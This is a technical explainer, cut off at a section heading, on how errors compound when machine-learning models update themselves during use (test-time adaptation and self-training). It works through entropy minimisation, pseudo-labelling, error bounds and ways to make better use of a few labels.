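# How errors compound when a model updates itself during use, and how to prevent it

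## What it means for a model to update itself during use

Engineers train most machine-learning models on a collection of data, then freeze them before use. A smaller but growing family of systems keeps changing during use, often without being told which of its answers were right. Researchers call this test-time adaptation or test-time learning, where "test time" means the period of use as opposed to training. It is useful because the data a model meets in use often differ from its training data, and correct labels for the new data are expensive or come late. The danger is that a wrong answer enters the model's memory and helps to produce the next wrong answer.

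Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering VLMs for Few-Shot Multimodal Time Series Classification via Tailored Agentic Reasoning*, built one such system, MarsTSC. It classifies time series, which are recordings of a quantity over time, such as a heartbeat trace. For each class, it gets at most three labelled examples for training and three more for validation. A vision-language model (one that reads both text and images) studies these examples as numbers and as line plots, then lists in bullet points what seems to set each class apart. The model then classifies unlabelled series one at a time, treating each of its answers as correct and drafting further notes on that basis. Notes that later series support are added to those it consults.

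On the DodgerLoopGame dataset, MarsTSC classified 88.4% of the series correctly with this revision running. The no-update baseline, which is the same model run on the same inputs with self-updates switched off, classified 81.2% correctly. Li and colleagues made this comparison on five datasets, and the gain ranged from 1.5 to 18 percentage points.

A self-update is a change a model makes to its own stored state during use, without a person supplying the correct answer. Stored state is whatever the update can change. In MarsTSC, it is the bank of notes. Li and colleagues name two conditions that make self-updates risky.

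Few-shot bias is the error in a model's representation of a class that comes from having seen only a few labelled examples of it. In *IPEC* (Liao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), the unmodified image classifier, choosing among five classes, was right 61.6% of the time with one labelled example per class and 77.9% with five, which gives an idea of the error's size.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital vision system that has to process images from a different scanner than the one used for its training images.

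### The cycle

Self-updating systems differ widely in how they work, but they follow the same five steps. IPEC, which Liao and colleagues propose, is a simple example. A neural network turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x), which gives the image a position in space. A class's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples.

1. Predict. A new image goes to the class whose prototype lies nearest.
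2. Form a training signal. No label is available, so IPEC uses its own prediction as one. A model's own prediction treated as if it were the correct answer is a pseudo-label.
3. Propose a change. Adding the image to the stored examples of the predicted class would move that class's prototype. A change that the system has computed but not yet kept is a candidate update.
4. Keep or reject. IPEC keeps the image only if its prediction clears two thresholds, one for how concentrated the probabilities are and one for the top class's lead over the runner-up. Otherwise it skips the image.
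5. Predict again, now with the revised prototype.

The revised prototype is a plain average over both kinds of example:

prototype = (sum of f(x) over labelled images + sum of f(x) over self-labelled images) / (total number of images)

With one image labelled by a person and nine labelled by the model, the person's label accounts for a tenth of the average. Liao and colleagues intend this, arguing that the average should approach the true centre of the class as confident images accumulate. Their proof assumes that the filter in step four is reliable. If the filter lets in many images from a neighbouring class, the average moves towards that class instead.

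Step five leads back into step two, so the cycle is a feedback loop. Each update changes the model's later outputs, and later updates are based on those outputs. A compounding error is one that makes further errors more likely because the system has stored and reused it. A model has collapsed when, after repeated self-updates, it produces only a few different outputs or its accuracy stays low.

### What a model can change

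Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call what changes "writable state" and list many kinds of it. Four matter most here.

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2020), Sun, Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights of a network's earlier layers for each new image.

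A model can also make a smaller update, to its normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain layers that subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive values in the range they were trained on. The means and deviations from training no longer fit when images are affected by fog or camera noise. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) recomputes them from each incoming batch of images. It also adjusts the scale and shift that the same layers apply next. These are weights, but they make up less than 1% of the total.

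Class prototypes are IPEC's stored state, and a written memory is MarsTSC's.

A language model holds the earlier part of a conversation in temporary working memory while it writes. Niu and colleagues don't count changes to this memory as the model updating itself, because no feedback prompts them and they are part of how the model normally runs. They also exclude systems that only collect data during use for later retraining.

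### Where the training signal comes from

Sun and colleagues used a self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answers can be generated from the data itself. Their program rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network had to predict the angle. The program knows the angle, so the training signal is never wrong, but predicting rotation is not the task the user asked for. Sun and colleagues showed for a simplified class of models that training on rotation helps recognition when, roughly speaking, the two tasks change the weights in similar directions.

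The other common signals relate directly to the user's question, and the model generates them itself. The simplest is a pseudo-label, which can be chosen by majority vote from several sampled answers. If a language model works out a sum eight times and gets 12 five times, 12 becomes the target. In verbal reflection, the model criticises its own answer and writes down a lesson, as in MarsTSC. Entropy minimisation rewards the model for confident predictions.

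None of these four contains independent evidence, meaning information about correctness that the updating model did not produce, such as a label, a program's output or outside text. Five votes for 12 all come from one model, and if it misreads the question the same way each time, a large majority of the votes will go to a wrong answer.

### Why lowering entropy raises confidence

Entropy minimisation deserves a closer look, because it drove much of the early work and its weakness can be derived in a few lines. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a model gives class c the probability p_c, then

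H = −Σ p_c log p_c

with the sum running over all the classes. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), a 90–10 split has 0.33, and complete certainty has zero. On each batch, Tent nudges its scales and shifts in whatever direction makes H smaller.

The true label appears nowhere in the formula. To see which way the nudge goes, take the raw scores s_c that a network computes before converting them into probabilities by the usual softmax function. Differentiating gives

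∂H/∂s_c = −p_c (log p_c + H)

H is the probability-weighted average of −log p_c. The most likely class has the smallest −log p_c, so its value is below the average, which makes the bracket positive and the derivative negative. A step that lowers entropy therefore raises the top score, whichever class has it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) state this as a formal proposition in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization*, and *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) has a proof in terms of probabilities.

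Suppose the picture shows a cat and the model gives "dog" 0.60 and "cat" 0.40. Applying the formula directly to the two scores, with a step size of 1, moves "dog" to 0.65, then 0.71, then 0.78. The steps grow at first, but according to *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021), the push for two classes is strongest near 0.82 against 0.18 and fades to zero as the prediction nears certainty. By then the model labels the cat a dog with near certainty, and minimizing entropy cannot correct the error.

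Entropy minimisation is closely related to pseudo-labelling. Rusak and colleagues write it as training on the model's own probabilities as soft targets that change at every step. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) likewise finds that the gradient of entropy minimisation behaves much like pseudo-labelling.

Lowering the entropy of a model's predictions often works because predictions made with high confidence are more often correct. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small images with added noise, blur and weather effects, Tent cut the error at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of the reduction came from recomputing the normalisation statistics, which alone brought the error to 17.3%. Lowering entropy removed the other three percentage points.

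The same procedure does harm when the starting predictions are poor. When a model trained on handwritten digits was shown photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues also noted that the objective for a single prediction can be trivially met by putting all the probability on the most likely class. They guarded against this by applying each adjustment to a whole batch at once.

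Adapting a model can also make its confidence less reliable even as its accuracy improves. When Rusak and colleagues adapted a standard image network to corrupted photographs, its errors fell substantially, but its calibration error rose from 2.3 to 10.6. Calibration error is the typical gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right. This matters for any system that, like IPEC, uses confidence to decide what to keep.

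### Updates that reset and updates that persist

Sun and colleagues ran their rotation method in two versions. The standard one starts every image from the original weights, takes ten small training steps, answers, and throws the changes away. The online one takes a single step per image and starts each time from wherever the last image left it. Write s₀ for the original state, x_t for the t-th input and U for the update:

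reset: s_t = U(s₀, x_t)

persistent: s_t = U(s_{t−1}, x_t)

Errors can compound across inputs only if the model's updates persist. If the model is reset after each image, a bad update can spoil the answer to that image, and repeated steps can make the model more confident in a wrong guess, but neither affects the next image. Without a reset, the model's state reflects all earlier inputs, including any it got wrong.

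They are also the ones that can accumulate useful changes. The online version generally beat the standard one on corrupted images, and on corrupted ImageNet its accuracy was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000 photographs. Sun and colleagues' condition for this was that the shift should stay the same or change smoothly.

Many systems fall somewhere in between. Tent can keep its changes indefinitely or return to the original weights whenever a new kind of data begins. Li and colleagues let MarsTSC's notes build up during a test run and reset them before the next. Niu and colleagues say the choice depends on how closely the inputs are related and how much harm a retained mistake would do.

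### From rotated images to edited notes

The idea is older than deep learning. Rusak and colleagues trace the term "self-learning" to Yakov Tsypkin, who in 1968 defined it as learning with no outside indication of whether the system's responses are correct. Its modern history begins with test-time training, which required engineers to build the rotation task into the original training. Tent removed that requirement and could be used with any trained classifier that produced probabilities, allowed gradients and had suitable normalisation layers.

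These early experiments mostly dealt with one kind of shift at a time. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) studied data streams that keep changing, such as the view from a car that drives out of a tunnel into glare. They argued that pseudo-labels get noisier as conditions change, so early mistakes are more likely to accumulate. Their method, CoTTA, averages predictions to make the pseudo-labels more stable and randomly restores a few weights to their original values. *RDumb* (2023) described runs in which a model first adapted well and then collapsed, and found that periodically resetting the model often worked better than a more elaborate safeguard.

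Researchers still dispute how soon such trouble arrives. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran Tent and a more selective variant, EATA, over a long stream of CIFAR-10-C images and found no sign of collapse. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated a CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, and a version of CoTTA with very slow averaging eventually fell behind a rival design. These results don't conflict, because the tests used different methods and stream lengths. The absence of collapse over one stream is weak evidence that a method will stay stable over a much longer one.

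Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models in two ways, which Niu and colleagues survey. Some systems change the model's weights. One does this by training the model to predict each next word of the user's prompt. Others sample many answers to a question, reward those that agree with the majority, and train on that reward. One such system, T³RL, also runs code to check the sampled answers, which adds independent evidence.

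In the other approach, the weights stay fixed and the model edits text. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank both distil past attempts into written strategies for later problems. MarsTSC also keeps its vision-language model fixed and stores everything it learns during use in notes that a person can read.

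## How an early mistake grows

The average of three examples is only a rough estimate of a class's true average. Suppose each input is a single number and there are two classes, whose values follow bell curves centered on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that assigns every input to the class with the nearest average, as IPEC does, has its boundary midway between the two averages. If it uses the true averages, the boundary is at 1.0. When the classes are equally common, this is the best possible boundary, and the classifier is right 84.1% of the time.

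An average of n examples has a standard error of 1/√n here. The boundary is half the sum of two such averages, so its standard error is

½ √(1/n + 1/n) = 1/√(2n)

With three examples per class, this comes to 0.41, compared with 0.71 for one example and 0.10 for fifty. A boundary at 0.6 is therefore an ordinary result with three examples. At first, accuracy drops only slightly, to 82.2%, but the classifier now gets 27% of the first class wrong and only 8% of the second.

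Suppose a new sensor adds 0.5 to every reading. The best boundary moves to 1.5, the learned boundary stays at 0.6, and accuracy falls to 75.6%. The unlucky draw alone lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and the shift alone would have lowered it by 2.9. Together they lower it by 8.6, because accuracy falls slowly near the best boundary and faster further away. If the draw had put the boundary at 1.4 instead, the two errors would almost have cancelled out. More labels from the old sensor would reduce the few-shot bias but not the shift.

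### One rule, two streams

Self-updating can repair both errors. Suppose the classifier labels a large batch of new inputs with its current boundary, averages the inputs it put in each class, moves the boundary to the midpoint of those averages, and repeats. Write p for the first class's share of the stream, φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area to its left. With the boundary at b, the inputs labelled "first class" average

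m₁ = [−p φ(b) + (1−p)(2Φ(b−2) − φ(b−2))] / [p Φ(b) + (1−p) Φ(b−2)]

The other average, m₂, can be calculated from the stream's overall mean, and the new boundary is (m₁ + m₂)/2. The table shows the results of this rule, with the original sensor, for a balanced stream and for one with 90% of its inputs in the first class.

| Pass | Balanced: boundary | Balanced: accuracy | 90% first class: boundary | 90% first class: accuracy |
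|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 82.2% | 1.00 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 83.5% | 0.77 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 83.9% | 0.62 | 75.1% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 84.1% | 0.52 | 72.3% |
| Settles at | 1.00 | 84.1% | 0.34 | 66.4% |

On the balanced stream, some inputs from each class always fall on the wrong side of the boundary. When the boundary is at 1.0, these two groups are the same size and shift the midpoint by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the midpoint doesn't move. Close to 1.0, moving the boundary moves the new midpoint only 0.56 times as far, so each pass removes 44% of the remaining error. The rule also adjusts to the new sensor without any new labels, moving the boundary from 0.6 to 0.98, then to 1.21, and on towards the correct value of 1.5.

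In every 1,000 inputs from the 90% stream, 143 first-class inputs and 84 second-class ones lie above 1.0, so most of the inputs labelled "second class" are mislabelled. They pull the second-class average down to 1.81, compared with 2.17 on a balanced stream. The first-class average falls too, because the group has lost its highest members and gained only 16 second-class inputs. With both averages lower, the boundary drops, more first-class inputs cross it, and the next pass starts from worse labels. By the time the boundary settles, the classifier puts 43% of the stream in the second class, which actually makes up 10% of it.

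Starting from a good boundary doesn't help. The best boundary for the 90% stream is 2.10, which gives 93% accuracy, but a classifier that starts there moves to 1.39 after one pass and ends at 0.34 like the others. On both streams, the end point depends only on the stream, so the original labels end up with no influence. The rule is k-means clustering, a standard method for splitting data into compact groups. The two most compact groups correspond to the classes on the balanced stream, but on the skewed stream the most compact split cuts through the large class.

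The damage depends on how skewed the stream is and how much the classes overlap. With 70% of inputs from the first class, the boundary settles at 0.78 and accuracy at 81%. If the first class still makes up 90% of inputs but the second class is centered at 4 instead of 2, a boundary that starts midway between them settles at 1.67, and accuracy falls only from 98% to 96%.

### When the rare class disappears

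The midpoint rule treats the classes as equally common and ends up finding the rare one everywhere. A model that also learns how common each class is can fail in the opposite direction. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of inputs it has put in each class, the boundary that follows from its estimates is

b = (m₁ + m₂)/2 + ln(q₁/q₂)/(m₂ − m₁)

On the 90% stream, a boundary starting at 1.0 moves to 1.36, 1.74 and then 2.10, which is the correct position. But it keeps moving and settles near 3.09, where the classifier recognises only 14% of second-class inputs. Its overall accuracy is still 91%, only one point higher than it would get by always answering "first class".

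This version is fragile even on the balanced stream. When the boundary is near 1.0, each pass removes only about 2% of the error, compared with 44% for the plain midpoint. If the boundary is below about 0.16, each pass moves it further from 1.0, until the classifier recognises only about 4% of first-class inputs. Above 1.84, the boundary drifts in the opposite direction, and the same happens to the second class. With three labelled examples per class, roughly one draw in 25 starts outside the range from 0.16 to 1.84. The drift there is a few thousandths per pass at first, so a short test would miss it.

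Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines it as wrong pseudo-labels reinforcing the model's own prediction errors. The idea also applies to language models that learn from their own majority votes or, as in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026), from text they have written.

Large image classifiers usually fail by assigning images to fewer and fewer classes. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tracked how many of 1,000 classes a model was effectively using in its pseudo-labels. That number fell slightly on balanced streams of corrupted photographs and more on skewed ones, and errors tended to rise as it fell. In one test, 50 classes supplied about 84% of the images, with a different set of 50 for each type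 of corruption. With fast updates, the model collapsed in two of three runs, and its average error was 86.8%. With slow updates on the same kind of stream, it remained stable, with an error of 47.5%.

Skew alone doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Amar and Lindenbaum found that when only 50 classes appeared at all, EATA with cautious updates improved over five passes, with error falling from 51.2% to 44.2%, because it was right to narrow its predictions to those classes. With faster updates on a stream where 50 classes dominated but the rest still appeared, its error rose from 58.1% to 78.6%.

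### How fast errors can multiply

In the worked example, the stream never changes once updating begins. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied data that keep shifting. In their procedure, gradual self-training, a model labels a fresh batch of data, a new model trains on those labels, and the new model labels the next, slightly different batch. They proved a limit on the error after T rounds under these assumptions:

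- There are two classes, and their shares never change.
- The classifiers are linear, with weights of length at most R.
- Between rounds, the inputs of each class move by at most a distance ρ, which is smaller than 1/R.
- In every round, some classifier of this kind would do well if it had the true labels.
- The inputs are not too large on average.

The error measure is the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for an answer that is right by a comfortable margin, and between 0 and 1 for an answer that is right by a smaller margin.

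The proof for one round assumes unlimited unlabelled data and an old model with loss a. An input moves by at most ρ, so its score changes by at most ρR. The old model can therefore mislabel only inputs whose score was already within ρR of the boundary or on the wrong side, and each of those had a loss of at least 1 − ρR. The fraction of wrong pseudo-labels, e, is then at most a/(1 − ρR).

Now let a* be the loss of the best available classifier on the new data. Measured against the pseudo-labels, its loss is at most a* + e. The new model fits the pseudo-labels at least as well, and switching back to the true labels adds at most e again. This gives

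new loss ≤ 2a/(1 − ρR) + a*

The 2 is there because the wrong labels do harm twice: they mislead the training, and they hide the resulting mistakes. Over T rounds the factor multiplies, and the loss is at most

β^(T+1) × a, with β = 2/(1 − ρR)

which is exp(cT) times a for some constant c. With limited data, a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√n joins a inside the multiplication, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs per round.

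The factor β is never below 2. If the inputs move half the permitted distance each round, β is 4, and a starting loss of 1% could become 64% after two rounds. After three, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. This is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues also constructed sequences of data on which the loss does grow exponentially. Even unlimited unlabelled data doesn't prevent this, because the errors come from the labels. The guaranteed minimum loss on these sequences doubles every two rounds, which takes a loss of 1% to 50% within 14 rounds.

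That result requires the data to shift. Kumar and colleagues show that when the data stay the same, the loss is at most (T + 1) times a, so it grows linearly at worst. Updating can still do harm, and they give a case where one round of updating doubles the loss, while the loss without updating stays the same.

In practice, gradual self-training often works well. Kumar and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits that slowly rotated by up to 60 degrees. Accuracy was 87.9% with gradual self-training, 31.9% with no updates, and 33.0% with self-training directly on the fully rotated digits. They also tried leaving out the intermediate rotations and gradually increasing the share of fully rotated digits. Accuracy was then only 33.5%, because each digit was either unrotated or fully rotated. The benefit of gradual self-training therefore depends on how much individual inputs change between updates.

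### A tighter bound

An exponential limit suggests that every extra round is dangerous, yet experimenters had found that a fair number of rounds helps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition. If ε₀ is the starting error and Δ the average shift between rounds, the error after T rounds is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

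The O and Õ omit constants and, for the last term, logarithms. TΔ is the total distance the data travel, and T/√n is the sampling error that builds up from one round of pseudo-labels to the next. The last term shrinks as the model sees more data overall. More rounds therefore add error from pseudo-labels but also supply more data, a trade-off described by He, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*. If the start and end points are fixed, there is a best number of rounds, and in the experiments of Wang, Li and Zhao the final error fell and then rose as they added rounds.

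The newer bound relaxes several of Kumar and colleagues' assumptions. It extends from the ramp loss to any loss that changes at a limited rate, and from linear classifiers to any family, including neural networks, whose outputs change at a limited rate and whose complexity is bounded. Kumar and colleagues limited how far any single input may move, while the newer bound uses an average distance, so a few outliers matter less. It measures that distance over inputs and labels together, so class shares may change as long as the change counts towards Δ. It also no longer requires a good classifier to exist in every round.

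The additive bound doesn't contradict the exponential example. It adds a term for the shift in every round, even if the model starts out perfect. Under Kumar and colleagues' assumptions, a model that starts out perfect stays perfect if the classes are cleanly separable and data is unlimited. Which bound is lower depends on the case.

The additive bound limits the harm from self-training, but it doesn't show that self-training beats never updating the model. The bound rests on a lemma that limits how much any fixed classifier's error can change when the data shift. That lemma applies equally to a model that never updates, so a frozen model's error is at most ε₀ plus a constant times TΔ, with no sampling terms.

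Whether a model learns from pseudo-labels also depends on their form. In the formula that Wang, Li and Zhao analyse, the new model trains to match the old model's raw output, which it can do perfectly by copying the old model and learning nothing. Kumar and colleagues had already warned of this. They insisted on hard labels, which record only the chosen class, and on regularisation, which limits the model so that it keeps a margin. On rotating digits, hard labels with regularisation reached 83.8% accuracy, against 44.1% with probabilities as labels and 45.8% without regularisation.

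### Repair or runaway

Kumar and colleagues show a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. Gradual self-training with unlimited data ends at the best possible classifier if each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud, the classifier starts close to the best one, and the clouds move slowly compared with the gap between them.

Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, need even less from the start. With two equally common clouds centred on μ and −μ, the first model only has to beat guessing. They use a training signal whose target moves along with the model. For squared error and a linear score w·x, each update is

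w ← w + η (w·x) x

where η is the step size. Repeating this turns w towards the direction in which the data vary most. In their model, that is the line between the two classes, so the loop corrects itself. If lighting varied more than the difference between the classes, the same update would turn w towards lighting. The rule works when the strongest pattern in the unlabelled data is the one the user cares about, and the update has no means of checking that.

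In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) derived a condition for runaway error from a two-class model much like the worked example. They deliberately flipped some pseudo-labels so that a chosen share of the inputs labelled class 0 really belonged to class 1. Suppose the stored average of class 0 has drifted 5% of the way towards class 1. If 8% of the inputs labelled class 0 are wrong, their average lies about 8% of the way across, so the update moves the stored average closer to class 1. If only 3% are wrong, the update moves it back. If the share of wrong labels stays above the drift for long enough, the model collapses and labels every input class 0. A faster update rate leaves less time to recover.

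Hoang and colleagues also ran RoTTA, a method built for changing data streams, on the same corrupted images 20 times. It did well for the first few passes, but its error then rose above that of a model that was never updated.

Such reversals have at least two explanations in recent theory. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, assume that the training signal and the true loss agree about which way to move the weights, up to a fixed bias ζ:

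⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

Here ψ is the loss the model can compute without labels, ℓ is the loss that matters, and α measures how well they agree. When the model is far from its best, ‖∇ℓ‖² is large and the right-hand side is positive, so a small enough step helps on average. As the model improves, that term shrinks until ζ outweighs it, and the next update is no longer guaranteed to help. Zhou and colleagues make this assumption only for weights near the original ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model whose weights have moved far from them.

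They also show that a batch of correlated inputs, such as consecutive video frames that look alike, carries less information than its size suggests. If the dependence between batches falls by a factor of four with each step, their formula divides the effective batch size by five, so 64 images stabilize an update about as well as 13 independent ones.

The other explanation is forgetting. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a linear model that repeatedly retrains on its own predictions for fresh inputs. Each round removes some of the noise left by the original labels, but also some of the signal. If the model has twice as many weights as examples, and the inputs vary 25 times as much along the signal direction as along the others, each round halves the remaining noise and loses about 4% of the signal, so early rounds help. After ten rounds, about a third of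 the signal is gone and little noise is left to remove. Error therefore falls and then rises, and it is best to stop partway.

Entropy minimisation can even make collapse the goal, since the same fully confident answer to every input satisfies it perfectly, as *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out. A common remedy adds a penalty, with weight λ, when the average prediction is lopsided. For K classes that should be equally common, *CAMA* (2026) proves that collapse stops being the best solution once

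λ > 1 − I/log K

where I measures how much the predictions differ from one input to the next. If the model already separates the inputs well, I is large and a light penalty is enough. If its predictions are vague and similar, λ has to be close to 1. The proof rules out collapse as the optimum, but it doesn't make the predictions correct.

Whether a system keeps using the original evidence also affects how errors grow. *Context Collapse* (2026) compares two ways of retraining a linear model on its own outputs. The error grows without limit when each round's data replace the previous round's, but converges when the data accumulate. Many systems try to preserve the original model's influence by taking pseudo-labels from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows that this only postpones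 the problem, because the original weights' share of the average shrinks with every update. If the teacher's previous weights make up 99.9% of each new average, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and under 1% after 5,000. Freezing the teacher keeps the model's errors out of it, but its pseudo-labels then never improve.

Niu and colleagues conclude from their review of the theory that it offers no general guarantee. An operator also can't tell from the predictions alone whether a loop is improving the model or making it worse. A collapsed model predicts only a few classes, but so does a healthy model when only a few are present, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that the two cases look the same without true labels.

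## Making the most of a few labels before the first update

In the worked example, much of the trouble began with a misplaced boundary, which the model had learned from just three labels per class. An operator can reduce that error before the first update by bringing in other data or getting more out of the same labels. The operator also has to decide how many labels to keep out of training for testing later updates.

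### Borrowing from similar classes

Most image networks have already trained on many well-labelled classes before they need to recognise a new one. In *Free Lunch for Few-shot Learning*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2021) use those classes to better estimate the new class's average and spread in the network's feature space, a method they call distribution calibration. Similar classes tend to have similar averages and spreads, so a system with one picture of an Arctic fox and hundreds of pictures of white wolves can use the wolves to estimate roughly how fox pictures vary.

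The method first takes the square root of every feature, which makes lopsided distributions more bell-shaped. For a labelled example with features x, it then finds the k well-sampled classes whose averages μ_i lie closest to x, and computes

μ′ = (x + Σ μ_i) / (k + 1)

C′ = (Σ C_i) / k + α

where C_i is the covariance of class i, a table of how its features vary and vary together, and α is a constant that widens the spread. Finally, it draws hundreds of artificial examples from a bell curve with this mean and covariance, and trains an ordinary classifier on them and the real example. With several labelled examples, it repeats the calculation for each.

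Yang and colleagues tested this on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs, with five new classes at a time. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.6% with one label per class and from 79.0% to 82.9% with five. Much of the one-label gain came from the square root, which raised accuracy to 64.3% without any borrowing.

Yang and colleagues set k to 2, so with one label, two thirds of the new average comes from other classes. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the midpoint of the two borrowed averages is a distance a from the true average. With K labels, and the same two neighbours each time, the plain average has a mean squared error of 1/K. The calibrated one has (2a/3)² + 1/(9K), which is smaller only if

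a < √(2/K)

The limit is 1.41 with one label and 0.63 with five, so as labels are added, borrowing soon stops helping unless the neighbours are very close. In the experiments, the gain was 21 points for malamutes, whose nearest class was 93% similar, and 10 points for ants, whose nearest was 71% similar. *Adaptive Distribution Calibration for Few-Shot Learning with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) also criticises how the method picks neighbours, because the method gives every sample of a class equal weight, although some matter more to the boundary.

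The borrowed statistics come from the original training data, so they contain nothing about a new scanner or sensor.

### Correcting prototypes with unlabelled data

Unlabelled inputs from the new setting do contain that information. Liu, Song and Qin (2019), in *Prototype Rectification for Few-Shot Learning*, use them in two ways. The first is to add a correction ξ to every unlabelled input:

ξ = (average of labelled features) − (average of unlabelled features)

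In the worked example, the classes are centred on 0 and 2, so a balanced labelled set averages about 1.0. If the new sensor adds 0.5 and the stream is balanced, the stream averages 1.5, and ξ = −0.5 cancels the fault. With the original sensor and the stream with 90% of its inputs in the first class, the stream averages 0.2, so ξ = +0.8. Applying this correction cuts accuracy from 84% to 62%, even though the sensor has no fault. *Unsupervised Embedding Adaptation via Early-Stage Feature Reconstruction for Few-Shot Classification* (2021) dropped this term in its tests with uneven classes because it made the results worse.

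The second correction uses pseudo-labels. For each class, the method takes the unlabelled images it is most confident about, eight in the main experiments, and averages them with the labelled ones:

P′ = Σ w_i x_i, with w_i = exp(ε cos(x_i, P)) / Σ_j exp(ε cos(x_j, P))

P is the original prototype, the cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way, and ε is 10. With one label per class, P is the labelled image. If eight pseudo-labelled images each have a cosine of 0.8 with P, the labelled image gets 48% of the weight, compared with 11% in a plain average like IPEC's.

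With both corrections, accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 61.8% to 70.3% with one label per class and from 78.6% to 81.9% with five. Nearly all of the gain came from the pseudo-labels.

The weights limit the harm from a wrong pseudo-label, but they measure similarity to the prototype that needs correcting. An image from another class gets a high weight if it resembles the one labelled example, while an unusual image from the right class gets a low one. Liu and colleagues correct the prototype once, starting from the labelled prototype. A system that kept using P′ as its next P would create the feedback loop described earlier.

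Their main tests also had exactly 15 unlabelled images of every class. In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2022), Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues instead drew each class's share of the unlabelled images at random and compared the method with SimpleShot, which ignores unlabelled data.

| Labels per class | SimpleShot | Rectified, even classes | Rectified, uneven classes |
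|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 69.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 80.1% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 84.0% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 85.7% | 84.6% |

Rectification is therefore most useful with one label per class, and by ten labels it can do more harm than good. Methods that force the predicted classes to be equally common did much worse. One of them, PT-MAP, lost about 17 points. Veilleux and colleagues' own method allows uneven predictions but still penalises putting everything in one class, and it beat SimpleShot at all four sizes. *Mind the Gap* (2025) addresses the problem during training by varying the class mix that a crop classifier learns from. The gains were largest with 20 or fewer labels per class.

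Inputs that belong to none of the known classes also reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added images from five unrelated classes to the unlabelled set, one-label accuracy fell from 70.3% to 64.6%, which was still higher than without correction.

### Hiding one label at a time

Language models can get more out of a few labels without using any pseudo-labels. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, start from a handful of solved examples of a task. They hide the answer to one, put the others in the prompt, and train the model to produce the hidden answer. The j-th exercise is

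d_j = ({(x_k, y_k) : k ≠ j}, x_j, y_j)

so ten examples give ten exercises, and changing the order of the examples in the prompt gives more. The training adjusts a small set of added weights, which the system uses for that task only.

The method uses only the answers that came with the task as training targets. The new question isn't used in training, so the model's guess about it can't become a target, as it can with majority voting and entropy minimisation. Unlike Sun and colleagues' rotation task, the method also trains the model on the user's own task.

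On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% with ten examples in its prompt and 57.8% after leave-one-out training. Training on the same ten pairs directly, without the other examples in the prompt, reached only 51.5%. Leave-one-out training works better because the model practices inferring a rule from examples, which it must then do on new questions.

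The gain was larger on ARC, a benchmark of puzzles about working out how one coloured grid turns into another. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, helped by extra exercises made by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, and by a vote among the answers to transformed versions of each puzzle. In a smaller test, removing the transformed exercises cut the number of puzzles solved by more than half.

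The method can still make performance worse. Two of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks got worse by at least two points, and accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The exercises also share the same few labels, so one misleading example affects nearly all of them. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that tasks with regular patterns benefit most, but they don't determine why. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) examines more broadly why test-time training works in foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data.

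### Starting from a network trained without labels

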